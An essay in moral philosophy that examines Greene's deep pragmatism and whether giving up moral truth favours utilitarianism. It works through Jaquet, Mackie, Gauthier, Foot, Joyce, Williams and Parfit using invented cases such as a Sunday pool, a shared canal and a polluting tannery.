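*Moral Tribes* presents the problem as a parable. Four tribes of herders live around a forest. One gives every family the same number of sheep, another gives bigger families more, the third divides the land into private plots, and the fourth owns everything in common. Each system works well enough until the forest burns down and all four tribes move onto the new grass. They quarrel over a few stray sheep and are soon burning down each other's buildings. They fight because each tribe has its own idea of what is fair, not because the herders are especially selfish.

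In *Deep Pragmatism*, Greene (2013) argues that people should settle disputes between groups by reasoning about consequences instead of relying on gut reactions. He compares the mind to a camera, with gut reactions as the automatic settings and deliberate reasoning as the manual mode. Gut reactions are fast, and good at getting members of one group to treat each other decently. They are much worse at settling disputes between groups, because neither evolution nor most people's upbringing prepared them for that.

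To show how gut reactions can mislead us, Greene describes an experiment he ran with a student, Jay Musen. Participants imagined that a typhoon had struck a poor country and that they could help by giving money. About 60 per cent said they had an obligation to help when they imagined being there on holiday, but only about 30 per cent did when they imagined that a friend was there, showing them everything by phone. They could help equally well in both cases. Greene suspects that the difference comes from a limit on human sympathy, though he admits he can't prove that distance is morally irrelevant.

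By this time he was calling his theory "deep pragmatism" because he thought "utilitarianism" was a terrible name. He also no longer denied outright that moral truth exists, but said that nobody has reliable access to it without begging the question.

Greene still wants people to trust their moral feelings in everyday life. Freiman (2015) argues in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition* that this works only if they believe those feelings are correct. Suppose a passenger leaves a taxi without paying a $20 fare. Reporting him would take the driver hours, and one report makes almost no difference to how many other passengers cheat. A driver who saw her anger merely as a useful device would let him go, but if every driver did the same, cheating would spread. Freiman would use utilitarianism to judge institutions but not to make such personal choices.

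This is awkward for Greene, who hopes people will stop thinking of their moral feelings as correct. But the driver may go to the police because she is furious, whether or not she thinks her fury reveals a moral fact. Freiman gives her a good reason not to calculate every time someone cheats her, and she can act on it without believing in moral truth.

### Five objections to deep pragmatism

Kraaijeveld and Sauer collect five objections from reviews of *Moral Tribes* and think that Greene can answer four of them:

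- Better instincts. If gut reactions are so good at producing cooperation, perhaps we should teach our descendants better ones instead of asking them to reason. Kraaijeveld and Sauer reply that somebody has to work out by reasoning which ones to teach. Greene gave a related answer in 2017 to the philosopher Peter Railton, who thinks people can learn good intuitions from experience. Greene said this requires representative experience and training aimed at the right values, and that groups in conflict may just train their members to take their own side.
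- Motivation. A group may see no reason to give up beliefs that make life meaningful for the sake of an abstract total. Greene says he is only addressing people who want a way out of the conflict. Kraaijeveld and Sauer accept this but call it a limitation, because the deepest conflicts involve the values that people are least willing to give up.
- Happiness. Groups will disagree about what happiness is and what produces it. Kraaijeveld and Sauer think it might still be progress if they argued about that instead, though they allow that this may be too optimistic.
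- Redundancy. If there is no moral truth, conflict between groups isn't morally bad, so there is no problem to solve. They reply that people can want to avoid violence and pain without thinking that any moral truth requires it.
- Incoherence. Greene says that nobody has access to moral truth, but he also says that some moral intuitions fail to track it. Kraaijeveld and Sauer think he can't have it both ways.

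The answer to the redundancy objection is right, since nobody needs a theory of moral truth to want a feud to end. The motivation objection is more serious than they suggest. In *Moral Tribes*, a 2013 Carnegie Council talk, Greene describes an experiment in which people in different cities could put money into a shared fund. The group did best if everyone contributed, and players could also pay to punish each other. In Copenhagen, people contributed a lot from the start. In Athens and Muscat, they contributed little throughout, and in such places some people who gave little paid to punish those who gave more. When the researchers asked why, some said they disliked the whole game and wanted everyone to know it. A group might react the same way if it were invited to settle its disputes by someone else's standard.

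### Can an intuition be unreliable if there is no truth for it to miss?

Greene calls intuitions about rights unreliable because they respond to things that don't matter and ignore things that do. This is like calling a thermometer unreliable because its readings often differ from the real temperature. But if nobody knows which things really matter, it is hard to see how Greene could know that these intuitions respond to the wrong ones.

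Kraaijeveld and Sauer argue that Greene can't defend his claim that certain moral intuitions are unreliable by allowing that moral truth is accessible. If it were, groups would do better to look for it than to settle for values they happen to share. They conclude that he has to drop the claim, which would let people propose a public standard based on rights again. This argument goes a little too far, because groups that can't agree on the moral truth may need a shared standard even if one of them has found it. But Greene would still have to explain how he knows that the intuitions are wrong.

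Greene could instead argue that some moral intuitions are undesirable, rather than unreliable, because acting on them leads to more deaths and less happiness. Kraaijeveld and Sauer reply that this is circular, because it judges intuitions by their effect on total happiness when Greene was supposed to be giving people who believe in rights a reason to judge things that way.

A more promising repair is to criticise people's intuitions by standards they already accept. Greene cites studies showing that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions. Nearly every juror would agree that it shouldn't. We can therefore tell a juror who was influenced by race that she has gone wrong by her own standard, without appealing to moral truth. This criticism isn't circular, because the standard isn't utilitarian.

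Greene's experiments with runaway trolley cases can help show whether this also works against rights. In each case, five workmen will die unless someone does something that kills one other person.

| How the one person dies | People who approve |
|---|---|
| Someone pushes him off a footbridge, and his body stops the trolley | 31% |
| The same, but with a pole | 33% |
| Someone on the footbridge uses a switch to drop him through a trapdoor, and his body stops the trolley | 59% |
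| The same, but with a switch some distance away | 63% |
| Someone knocks him off a footbridge while running to a switch that turns the trolley away | 81% |
| Someone uses a switch to turn the trolley onto the track where he is standing | 87% |

Many people approve of using a switch to drop a man through a trapdoor in a footbridge if this saves five others, but not of pushing him off. Greene asks what you would say if a friend phoned from the footbridge to ask whether to kill one person to save five. You wouldn't say that it depends on whether there is a switch. Most people will probably agree that the switch shouldn't matter, so if it does affect their judgment, they have a reason of their own to reconsider.

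But thinking again could lead them to decide either that pushing the man is fine or that the trapdoor is as bad as pushing. Greene admits that this comparison alone doesn't show which reaction is mistaken. About 40 per cent disapprove of the trapdoor too, so the comparison gives them no reason to change their minds. They may think it wrong to use a man's body to stop a trolley, whatever the method.

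Greene replies that most people don't apply this principle consistently. In another version, 81 per cent approve of diverting the trolley, even though the side track loops back towards the five and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. He also says that nobody has justified the principle except by appealing to intuitions. Both points are fair. But someone could apply the principle consistently and disapprove of diverting the trolley in the loop case too. And Greene can't justify counting everyone's happiness equally without also appealing at some point to what people care about. This repair therefore lets him criticise prejudice and careless inconsistency, but it doesn't rule out a carefully considered belief in rights.

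### Other ways to be impartial

Nagel makes a similar point about optical illusions. Greene compares the intuition against pushing the man to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal even after you measure them. Nagel answers that adding up happiness differs from measuring a line because everyone accepts the measurement, while someone who believes in rights doesn't accept that the happiness total settles what to do.

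Nagel also thinks Greene relies on a moral claim without acknowledging it. Greene writes that he spends money on his own children that would do more good for starving children far away, and that he would rather admit to being a hypocrite than mistake his "species-typical moral limitations" for ideal values. Nagel objects that psychology can't show there are values we should ideally live by. Greene could reply that he only means the values he would choose for the human race. He asks readers whether they would rather create a species like ours or one whose members cared about everyone equally, and he expects them to choose the second. But plenty of people would choose a species with devoted parents and close friends, and on Greene's own view they wouldn't be mistaken about any fact.

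Greene also treats impartiality and maximising happiness as the same thing, but Nagel thinks they are different. You can be impartial by giving every person the same protected area of freedom, or by putting the most urgent needs first. Either approach could favour the residents over the runway. So a group that believes in equal rights may be just as impartial as the utilitarians. Nagel himself would combine rights with some concern for everyone's welfare. This is less tidy than adding up everyone's happiness and won't settle every case, but more groups might accept it.

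### What counts as happiness, and whose?

Goodin's practical answer to disagreements about happiness is for officials to promote people's basic interests, meaning resources that are useful whatever people want from life. Money and health are examples. Pleasures and preferences vary widely, but basic interests are much the same for everyone in a society. A government can see that monks and bankers both need clean water without deciding which group is happier. Much of what governments do concerns basic interests, and focusing on them makes it easier to compare people's welfare.

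Utilitarianism is less helpful when a group's main concern isn't a resource. Suppose a council is deciding whether to open the swimming pool on Sundays. Opening it would give 400 swimmers 3 units of welfare each, but it would upset 300 religious residents, who would lose 2 units each. The gain of 1,200 units exceeds the loss of 600, so a utilitarian council would open the pool. The religious residents could accept all these numbers and still object. They want the pool closed because they think God forbids work on Sundays, and the council has counted this belief only as a source of distress.

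They could also accept the utilitarian standard but dispute the estimates of harm and benefit. If people who break the Sabbath risk eternal misery, no amount of pleasure from swimming could outweigh that risk, so the council would have to argue about religion again.

In other disputes, the groups disagree about whose happiness to include. Kevin Tobia, one of the reviewers whom Kraaijeveld and Sauer discuss, asked whether Greene's "everyone" includes animals and people who don't exist yet. In the abortion debate, a ban might prevent a very large loss if the happiness that a foetus would have in later life counts, but otherwise the total depends mostly on the happiness of the woman and her family. Two people could therefore agree completely about what happiness is and still reach opposite totals.

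Greene has said he doesn't think there is a "magic bullet", according to Harvard's *‘Deep pragmatism’ as a moral engine*. The council could try opening the pool only on Sunday afternoons, after the morning services. This might not produce the highest total, and it wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks the whole day is holy. But many people on both sides might accept it because they have to go on living in the same town.

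## Does giving up moral truth favour utilitarianism over its rivals?

Residents who compromise on opening a pool on Sunday afternoons don't need to share a moral theory, only a wish to live together peacefully. In *Utilitarianism for the Error Theorist*, Jaquet thinks such a wish gives people who believe no moral theory is true a reason to live by a utilitarian one. J. L. Mackie and David Gauthier also built moral systems without relying on objective values, but both rejected utilitarianism. They differ from Jaquet mainly over what people want and will put up with, so giving up moral truth does not by itself favour utilitarianism.

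### What should an error theorist do with morality?

Error theorists, who think that all moral claims are untrue, face what philosophers call the "now what" question of what they should do with their moral beliefs. Since they think that nobody morally ought to do anything, "should" here means what would serve the aims they already have. People with different aims may need different answers.

Imagine a shop assistant who has accepted the error theory and would like to take £20 from the till. Philosophers have offered her five kinds of advice:

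- Abolitionists, such as Richard Garner, tell her to stop thinking in moral terms. She can still ask whether she wants to hurt the owner or risk her job.
- Conservationists, such as Jonas Olson, tell her to go on believing that stealing is wrong while she is at work, although she denies it when she thinks about philosophy.
- Fictionalists, such as Richard Joyce, tell her to make-believe that stealing is wrong. At the till she thinks and talks as if it were, but if someone seriously asks her whether there are moral facts, she says no.
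- Revisionary expressivists tell her to replace the belief with an attitude, so that she simply disapproves of stealing. This is the answer that Svoboda (2015), in *Why Moral Error Theorists Should Become Revisionary Moral Expressivists*, defends.
- Revisionary naturalists, such as Matt Lutz, tell her to replace it with a true belief about ordinary facts, for instance that the theft would leave the owner short.

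Joyce is partly concerned with self-control. If the assistant weighs only her chance of being caught, she may talk herself into taking the money, while the thought that she mustn't steal leaves less room for excuses. But if she treats that thought as a fiction, she can drop it whenever she likes, and she will most want to when she has a chance to steal. Olson's advice avoids this problem because at work she really does believe that stealing is wrong, though it requires her to keep believing something she has concluded is untrue.

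Lenman (2014), in *Ethics without errors*, objects both to abolishing moral talk and to keeping it as a useful fiction. People who give up moral words still have to decide how to treat each other, and they often bring the old standards back under new names. And if a rule against theft is useful, that is already a reason to have it, so nobody needs to pretend that it is also true. This argument is convincing as a reason for a town to have the rule, but less convincing as a reason for the assistant to obey it, because she can see that her £20 will make almost no difference to how well the rule works.

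Whichever advice she takes, she still has to decide which moral claims to keep, unless she drops them all. She could make believe that Ross's list of duties, a code of family honour or the principle of utility is true.

### Jaquet's utilitarian fiction

Jaquet considers a future society where most people accept the error theory but still want to cooperate and settle conflicts peacefully. He writes as a fictionalist, but he means the argument to work for any response to the error theory except abolition.

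He first argues that everyone in this society should adopt the same fiction. Suppose a bomb is about to go off, and the only way to find it is to torture the man who planted it. If one police officer's fiction forbids all torture and another's allows torture that saves lives, they will disagree about what to do, and each will think the other corrupt. Disagreement also tempts people to leave the fiction, as when a meat-eater losing an argument with a vegan says that ethics is subjective anyway. And people with different fictions would talk past each other, like a boy who pretends his father is a king and a sister who pretends he is an ogre.

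To choose the shared fiction, Jaquet borrows Harsanyi's idea of a choice made in ignorance of one's own position:

1. People should adopt the fiction that rational contractors would choose if they knew everything about their society except which position each of them would occupy.
2. Each contractor would choose the fiction that gave them the highest expected welfare.
3. Each contractor has an equal chance of occupying every position, so this is the fiction whose acceptance would produce the most welfare overall.
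4. So people should adopt the fiction whose acceptance would produce the most welfare overall.

This fiction would contain simple rules such as "Torture is always wrong" instead of the command to maximise welfare. Like Hare, Jaquet expects people to do better with such rules, because those who try to maximise welfare calculate badly. He quotes the philosopher Krister Bykvist, who suspects that when American commanders in Vietnam made what they called utilitarian calculations, the results often favoured American lives. But Jaquet thinks the fiction would also include some principles that few non-utilitarians defend, such as a duty to give a tenth of one's income to charity.

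The fiction would also protect babies and animals only indirectly. The contractors all know that they will be capable of moral thought, so they maximise the welfare of people who are. Babies and animals are protected only because most of those people care about them. If everyone stopped caring about pigs, the fiction would no longer include duties to pigs. Bentham and Singer count animal suffering directly, so Jaquet's conclusion is narrower than the theory they defend.

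### Do intuitions still count?

Rawls would reject the third premise, because he thought the contractors should not know their chances and should guard against ending up in the worst position. He wanted to describe the choice so that its results would fit people's considered moral judgements, and he thought contractors who knew the chances might accept even slavery if it produced enough welfare. Jaquet answers that an error theorist can't reason like this, because if there are no moral truths, intuitions about slavery don't reveal any and so shouldn't influence how we set up the choice.

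An intuition that is not evidence of a moral fact can still be good evidence of what someone wants and will live with, so giving up moral truth may help utilitarianism less than it seems to at this point. A woman who can't bear the thought of slavery has a reason not to adopt a fiction that might permit it, whether or not slavery is truly wrong. Jaquet needs to take such facts into account, because he says that nobody will adopt a fiction that offers them nothing.

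Jaquet discusses a similar objection from Don Loeb, who thinks error theorists would want moral principles that fit their own concerns, such as freedom or equality, instead of the most advantageous ones. Jaquet replies that satisfying those concerns is already part of each person's welfare. He adds that other people's concerns track moral facts no less reliably than mine, so I should agree to give them equal weight. That doesn't follow from the lack of moral facts. Even if no colour is objectively the best one for a wall, I don't have to give my neighbour's favourite colour the same weight as mine when I paint my kitchen.

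Jaquet also has a better reason, that other people won't join in a fiction that ignores what they care about. But this gives me a reason to offer them only as much as it takes to get them to join, which depends on how much I need them and how much they need me.

The second premise has a related difficulty. Suppose a man who hates torture can save his family only by torturing a terrorist. He would be miserable without them, so torture would give him the higher expected welfare, but it may still seem rational for him to refuse. Jaquet suggests one reply is that if all reasons depend on desires, a rational person does whatever best satisfies his desires, so the man should torture the terrorist. Another is that we must keep such personal values away from the contractors, or they would never agree on a fiction. This second reply makes agreement easier but makes the contractors less like the people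 who will have to live by the fiction.

### Mackie and the "ethics of fantasy"

Mackie, in *Ethics* (1977), denied that there are objective values but did not want people to stop making moral judgements, so scholars dispute whether he was an error theorist in today's sense. Berker argues in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* that Mackie wasn't a moral nihilist of any kind, and Ridge (2020) reads him as wanting to drop only the moral claims that contain the error. Either way, Mackie thought people have to make a morality because there is none to discover, so they need to know what they want it to do.

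Mackie's answer starts from people's limited sympathies. People care much more about themselves and those close to them than about strangers, and they compete for scarce goods. Mackie describes two soldiers who hold neighbouring posts against an attack. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each has a 60 per cent chance of surviving if both stay and a 30 per cent chance if both run. If only one runs, he has an 80 per cent chance and the man who stays has a 10 per cent chance. Each soldier does better by running, whatever the other does, so two men who care only about survival will both run and halve their chances. If both are too ashamed to desert, they will stay and be safer.

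Mackie thought that morality "in the narrow sense" has the same function for everyone, which is to restrain self-interest in ways that benefit nearly all of us. According to a 1978 review in The New York Review of Books, he saw that this works only if people regard morality as more than a device and don't recalculate each time whether to obey it. In the broad sense, a person's morality includes all the priorities they live by, and Mackie expected these to vary widely.

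He called utilitarianism "the ethics of fantasy", partly because he thought people would never regularly act for the sake of the general happiness. He expected that people told to do so would admire the principle and carry on much as before.

Jaquet's fiction partly avoids this objection, because it contains only rules that do good when real people accept them. But he answers the complaint that utilitarian rules are too demanding by saying that people can accept a fiction without always acting on it. Mackie could say that this is what he meant by fantasy. Whether it is depends on how often people fail to follow the rules. Most people who value honesty lie occasionally, and the value still influences them. But a rule about giving away a tenth of one's income would be a fantasy if everybody praised it and nobody gave anything.

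Mackie also objected that utilitarianism allows one person's happiness to replace another's. *Utility and Rights* (Frey, 1984) describes how an extreme version of this worry leads critics to prefer theories of rights. If only the total amount of pleasure counts, and a killing would frighten or grieve nobody, it is not wrong to kill a man and bring an equally happy one into existence. In *Rights, utility, and universalization* (1984), published in the same collection, Mackie proposed a morality based on rights that protect each person separately. These included rights to life, health, liberty and the pursuit of happiness, and rights connected with property and reasonable expectations.

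In his reply to Mackie in the same volume, Hare found such objections mysterious, since many critics of utilitarianism believe that people have a right to equal concern, and utilitarians show equal concern by giving equal weight to everyone's equal interests. But Mackie can say that he shows it too, by giving each person something that nobody may take away to increase total utility. Someone who denies moral truth can't hold that equal concern really requires one of these approaches rather than the other, and can only ask which she would rather live under.

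The reviewer concluded that if Mackie is right, no one can have a reason to sacrifice their own idea of the good life to maximise the general welfare. This is true of the orchid-breeder but not of the nurse, whose idea of a good life involves doing a lot for the general welfare. Mackie's broad morality leaves her free to live that life.

### A bargain over water

Mackie didn't say exactly how people should divide the benefits of cooperation, but Gauthier did in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He treated value as dependent on each person's preferences, and asked which constraints rational people would accept even if they took no interest in each other's welfare.

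Suppose Ed and Dora own neighbouring farms and could dig a canal together. Without it, Ed's good land gives him 60 units of welfare and Dora's dry land gives her 10. They can divide the water in different ways, and each unit of welfare Ed gives up lets Dora gain two, until her fields have all the water they can use.

| | Ed | Dora | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No canal | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Ed takes the whole gain | 100 | 10 | 110 |
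| Gauthier's bargain | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Dora takes the whole gain | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Highest total | 50 | 110 | 160 |

A utilitarian chooses the division that gives Ed 50 and Dora 110. Ed will refuse it, because he gets 60 without the canal. Under Gauthier's rule, Ed and Dora each claim the whole gain, then give up the same proportion of it. Ed claims 100, which is 40 more than he has now, and Dora claims 90, which is 80 more. If each gives up half of that gain, Ed gets 80 and Dora gets 50.

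Now suppose Dora finds a spring on her land that gives her 50 units without the canal. Ed can then claim no more than 80, since any larger share would leave her worse off than having no deal. Dora still claims 90. When each gives up half of the gain, they both get 70. Dora gets 20 units more than in the first bargain only because she can now do better without Ed, since the canal and everyone's need for water are the same as before. The utilitarian still recommends 50 for Ed and 110 for Dora.

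This gives Ed an incentive to weaken her. If he secretly blocked the spring, he could bring her back to 10 and collect 80 instead of 70. Gauthier ruled this out by requiring that nobody enter the bargain with an advantage gained by making others worse off. He argued that people have no good reason to keep agreements that others have forced on them. That is a good argument when the weaker party can resist or leave, but if Dora can do neither, it is hard to see what self-interested reason Ed would have to unblock the spring.

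Gauthier's theory also doesn't protect a third neighbour who is too ill to dig and has nothing to trade. It bases morality purely on mutual advantage, and Ed and Dora gain nothing by including her. Gauthier accepted that his theory excludes people who can't contribute. Many people will find this much worse than anything utilitarianism implies about canals. If they care what happens to her, they can reject the theory for that reason without believing in moral facts.

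The example also counts against Jaquet's first premise, that a fiction will be minimally attractive to everyone only if the contractors would choose it. Contractors who might turn out to be either farmer would choose the highest total, which gives them an expected 80 units, over Gauthier's bargain, which gives them 65. But Ed knows which farmer he is, and the contractors' choice is worse for him than no canal, while both farmers gain from the bargain that the contractors would reject.

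Jaquet could answer that people adopt a moral fiction for life, not just for the canal case, and that Ed may gain on other occasions from rules that cost him something here. This is a fair reply when people's positions might be reversed. If Ed thought he had more than a one in three chance of ending up in Dora's position, he would expect to gain more from maximising the total than from Gauthier's bargain. So people who can't tell who will be ill, poor or old have a selfish reason to accept rules that are closer to utilitarian ones. But some people are fairly sure they will keep their advantages. Jaquet is right that they would lose a lot if nobody shared any moral rules, but this only gives them a reason to share some rules with their neighbours, and they can hold out for rules that suit them.

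### Blackburn on attitudes and consequences

Simon Blackburn, a non-cognitivist, thought there was at least an affinity between denying moral facts and judging by consequences. On his view, people project their attitudes onto the world and then speak as if they had found moral qualities there. He didn't think such projection makes ordinary moral judgements mistaken. If Mabel laughs at Fred's whiskers, and Fred tells her that funniness is only a projection, she has no reason to stop laughing.

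According to Kodama's Japanese summary of Blackburn's 1985 essay *Errors and the Phenomenology of Value*, Blackburn thought that moral attitudes help people live together smoothly. Someone who explains morality this way will find it natural to judge moral attitudes by how well they do this, and less natural to believe in duties unrelated to human needs.

Blackburn would ask what happens when people in general have a particular sense of duty, rather than judge each act separately. Suppose Fred and Mabel want to marry and would probably be happy, but Fred gives her up because he feels that duty forbids it. Someone who looked only at this act might tell him to marry her. But if things go better when people in general have a sense of duty like Fred's, he has a reason to act on it, even if he knows that his upbringing produced it.

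The affinity is real, but it doesn't establish utilitarianism. Mackie also thought that morality helps people cooperate, and he used this to argue for rights. Ed and Dora can cooperate on Gauthier's terms, even though their total is then 30 units below the highest possible. People can also value a practice for reasons other than those that explain why it exists. Marriage may have developed partly as a way to pass on property, but a couple with no property can have good reasons to marry.

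Smart and Greene both expected that giving up moral truth would weaken people's feelings about rules and rights more than their benevolence, but it also deprives utilitarians of an argument. Sidgwick could have told Ed it was an axiom that, from the point of view of the universe, Dora's welfare matters as much as his own, however weak her bargaining position. A utilitarian who gives up moral truth can't appeal to that axiom and has to hope that Ed cares about Dora.

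If Ed, Dora and the nurse all became error theorists, their choices about the water would not have to change. Ed would still turn down any canal that left him with less than 60 units. Dora would still want as much water as she could get, and the nurse, if she owned Ed's farm, would still give Dora the water.

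## What force does a personal or cultural theory have for those who do not share it?

If the nurse owned Ed's farm, she would give Dora the water because she cares about Dora. This gives Ed no reason to do the same. Critics think this is the main fault in any utilitarianism that rests on a person's aims or a culture's values, and they say that such a theory has no force for people who don't share them. But a theory can have several kinds of force, and it can lose one and keep another:

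- Motivation: it moves people to act.
- Reasons: it gives people a reason to comply even if they don't want to.
- Correction: it gives its supporters grounds to call other people mistaken.
- Standing: it entitles its supporters to blame people who don't comply, or to force them to.

Imagine an island of 1,000 people. The 900 who live in the town want each other to fare well, and their council decides everything by adding up welfare, but it leaves out the 100 people who live on the marsh and speak another language. The town has opened a tannery that empties its waste into the river the marsh people drink from. Each townsperson gains 2 units of welfare and each marsh-dweller loses 50. The council counts a gain of 1,800 units, while a utilitarian counts a net loss of 3,200. The nurse, who comes to work on the island, wants the tannery to close, and so does a schoolteacher who grew up in the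 town.

### Would a moral truth move the town?

The nurse tells the council that the marsh children are ill, and a councillor answers that he knows and doesn't care. Even if moral realism is true and the nurse correctly adds that he morally ought to close the tannery, he can still not care. Realists can accept this. David Enoch, a leading defender of realism, thinks a person can judge an act to be wrong without being moved to avoid it. Manne and Sobel point out in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree* that Enoch's view even allows for someone who agrees that torturing dogs is seriously wrong and wants to do it for that very reason.

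So a moral truth wouldn't move the councillor just by being true, but believing in one might. Hewitt (2008), in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, argues that people who think an independent standard makes their moral judgements right or wrong feel pressure to correct bias in their own favour, and that anti-realists don't feel this pressure in the same way. This could help the teacher, because townspeople who think there is a right answer about the marsh may suspect that cheap leather has biased their own answer. But the town's preacher may assure them that the town is morally in the right, and they would probably rather believe him. Experiments would be needed to show whether realists are less biased.

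Philippa Foot, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, thought people worry too much about what would happen if morality depended on what people care about. Her example is the siege of Leningrad, where each citizen's protection from the Germans depended only on other citizens happening to share their devotion to the city, and this doesn't seem to have troubled them. Foot suggested that people might be less likely to desert morality if they saw themselves as volunteers fighting together against inhumanity and oppression. The example slightly overstates the role of volunteering, since the Soviet authorities also punished deserters. It also concerns people who already shared a cause, so it applies to the nurse and the teacher, who can volunteer for the marsh, but not to the councillor, who hasn't.

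### Does the councillor have a reason to stop?

Foot's main question was whether morality gives people like the councillor a reason to act. Kant thought it did, and that this distinguishes moral rules from hypothetical imperatives. Foot noticed that we use "should" in two ways. If I tell a traveller that he should take a certain train, I take it back when I learn that he isn't going home after all, but if I tell him that he morally should keep a promise, I don't take it back because he would rather not.

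So far this supports Kant. But a club secretary who tells a member that he shouldn't bring ladies into the smoking room won't take back the "shouldn't" even if the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks of him. The rule that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person also applies to people who think it is nonsense. Hardly anyone believes that these rules give everybody a reason to comply. Moral rules may likewise apply to everyone without giving everyone a reason to follow them.

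Foot concluded that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". The councillor is not necessarily irrational either, because irrational people defeat their own purposes and he is achieving his. She suspected that people who insist he simply *has to* stop are expressing a feeling that strict moral teaching gave them. She compared this to feeling as if one is falling without believing that one is moving downwards.

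On this view, the nurse can call the tannery wrong and the councillor callous, whatever he wants, which is more than her critics expect. But different groups, like different clubs, have their own rules. The council's rules permit the tannery, and the nurse's rules apply to the councillor only in the same sense that his apply to her.

Joyce, in *The Myth of Morality*, thinks that what remains isn't morality. He says the whole point of moral talk is to judge acts and people with a particular force, so redefining moral words to no longer claim this force takes away their purpose. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Myth of Morality*, Joyce holds that we wouldn't understand a claim as moral if it didn't purport to give categorical reasons. He then argues that there are none, because all reasons depend on a person's interests and desires. Joyce compares moral words to the Polynesian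 word "tapu". An explorer can report that the islanders consider something tapu, and can see that the idea serves them well, but it would be strange for him to call the thing tapu himself if he thought the framework mistaken.

People sometimes keep a word after such a discovery, though. "Atom" originally meant something that couldn't be cut, and physicists kept the word after they had split one. "Wrong" may be more like "atom" than like "tapu", since someone who stops believing in categorical reasons can still use it to pick out the acts she condemns and be understood. If Joyce is right, the nurse can still use it as part of the make-believe he recommends, but not to say what she really believes. Speaking in earnest, she would tell the council that its tannery is making 100 people ill to give the others a small benefit, and that she opposes it. The councillor would have just as much reason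 to listen as before. Joyce's argument against categorical reasons applies to every other moral theory too, so a believer in rights could not give him a better reason.

In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, starting from what already motivates him, could motivate him to do it. Philosophers call these internal reasons. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic, and the bottle he takes for gin contains petrol. He thinks he has a reason to mix the contents with tonic and drink the mixture, but he doesn't. People can also have reasons they don't know about. If waste from the tannery is seeping into the town's own well, for example, the councillor may have a reason to close the tannery without knowing it. And because Williams counts imagination as part of deliberation, the councillor may also have a reason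 to close it if vividly imagining a marsh child's illness would change his mind.

The teacher is better placed than the nurse to find such reasons. She may know that the councillor lost a son to fever, or that every child in the town learns how three ports turned away its founders, and she can ask whether the town wants to do the same. If nothing of this kind would move the councillor even after he had thought it through, Williams would let her call him selfish or brutal, but would say she is bluffing if she adds that he has a reason to stop.

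### Can pain bind the unwilling?

Mackie doubted that any fact could give a person a reason regardless of what he wanted. Hedonist realists think that pain does. Hewitt's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. All unpleasant experiences share a felt quality, and "badness" is the only accurate description of it.
2. We get our concept of badness from feeling this quality, so whether an experience is bad doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about it.
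3. The badness of one person's experience gives other people a reason too, and it would be arbitrary to ignore some people's bad experiences and not others.
4. So everyone ought to promote the greatest total balance of good experience over bad.

In *Hedonic Reasons as Ultimately Justifying and the Relevance of Neuroscience*, Katz (2008) argues against Joyce for the more cautious view that reasons based on pleasure and pain very likely have some objective standing.

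The first two steps are plausible for severe pain. A child's cramps seem bad whether or not anyone thinks they are. But the third step has the same gap as Mill's proof. The councillor can agree that the child's pain is as bad as his own would be, and still find it easier to ignore because he doesn't feel it. He may also admit that it is arbitrary to care about one and not the other, but this will bother him only if he wants to treat similar pains alike.

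Hewitt's view still improves on the comparison with club rules, because it lets the nurse point to what is happening to the child, not just to a rule. However, she can do this whether or not she thinks the child's pain gives everyone a reason.

### Does anything matter without objective reasons?

According to *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016), Peter Singer's collection of essays by Derek Parfit's critics and defenders, Parfit argued that nothing matters if there are no objective truths about what we have reason to do and want. He also rejected theories that reduce such truths to truths of some other kind. If one of those theories were correct, he wrote, he, Sidgwick and Ross "would have wasted much of our lives".

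In *What Matters about Meta-ethics?*, Mark Schroeder argues that Parfit did not waste his life. His premises are that Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* is one of the past century's most important contributions to ethics, that progress in ethics is one of the things that matter most, and that nobody who makes such a contribution to something so important has wasted his life. None of these premises mentions irreducible truths, and Schroeder, who thinks that truths about what matters reduce to other truths, can accept them all.

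This is a good defence of Schroeder's own theory, but it doesn't protect every view that Parfit attacked. Schroeder concedes that his argument would face problems if the crudest forms of non-cognitivism were true, because there might then be no progress in ethics. It would also fail if an error theory about all values were true, because then nothing would matter.

R. M. Hare gave a simpler answer in his essay *Nothing Matters*. A Swiss student staying with the Hares read a novel by Camus and announced in despair that nothing mattered. He and Hare agreed that people use the word "matters" to express concern, and Hare pointed out that the student was concerned about many things. The student had thought that mattering was something things do, and that he had discovered they don't do it. Parfit would reply that Hare had changed the subject, since Parfit wanted to know whether the student's concerns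 were worth having. But this reply doesn't show that the student should stop being concerned.

The philosopher Sharon Street holds that there are truths about what each person ought to do, but that these truths depend on that person's own values. Sepielli, reviewing *Does Anything Really Matter?*, says she shows easily enough that anyone can be wrong about them. The councillor, for example, may value hospitality to strangers and never have noticed that the marsh people are strangers. But Street accepts that someone could have cruel values that fit together perfectly, and that such a person would have no reason to change. If the town's values were like this, her theory would give the nurse no argument that the town had reason to change.

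In the same collection, Larry Temkin objects that Parfit overlooks the possibilities between fully objective values and no real values. Values could depend on minds, or differ between groups, and still be fairly strong. For example, the marsh people's health matters to them and their families, and it would matter to most outsiders who learned about the river. The councillor's indifference doesn't change this, and neither Parfit's theory nor Street's will make him care about their health.

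### Can the nurse call the town mistaken?

The nurse can correct the council's facts. If the council says the marsh people are used to the water, she can count the sick. She can also look for inconsistencies in its values. But suppose the council has its facts right and its values are consistent. The forum post *Realism and Rationality* says that if we really gave up realism, we could still "express attitudes at one another", but not do much else.

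Enoch, in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, uses a joke to show that people think of morality differently from matters of taste. A child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. This is funny because spinach wouldn't be yucky to him if he liked it. Now suppose the nurse says she is glad she didn't grow up in the town, because then she would have approved of the tannery, and the tannery is wrong. Her remark isn't funny, because we think the tannery would be wrong even if she approved of it. Enoch makes the same point about a society in which everyone accepts discrimination against women. He says the discrimination would still be wrong, which is why reformers there would fight it.

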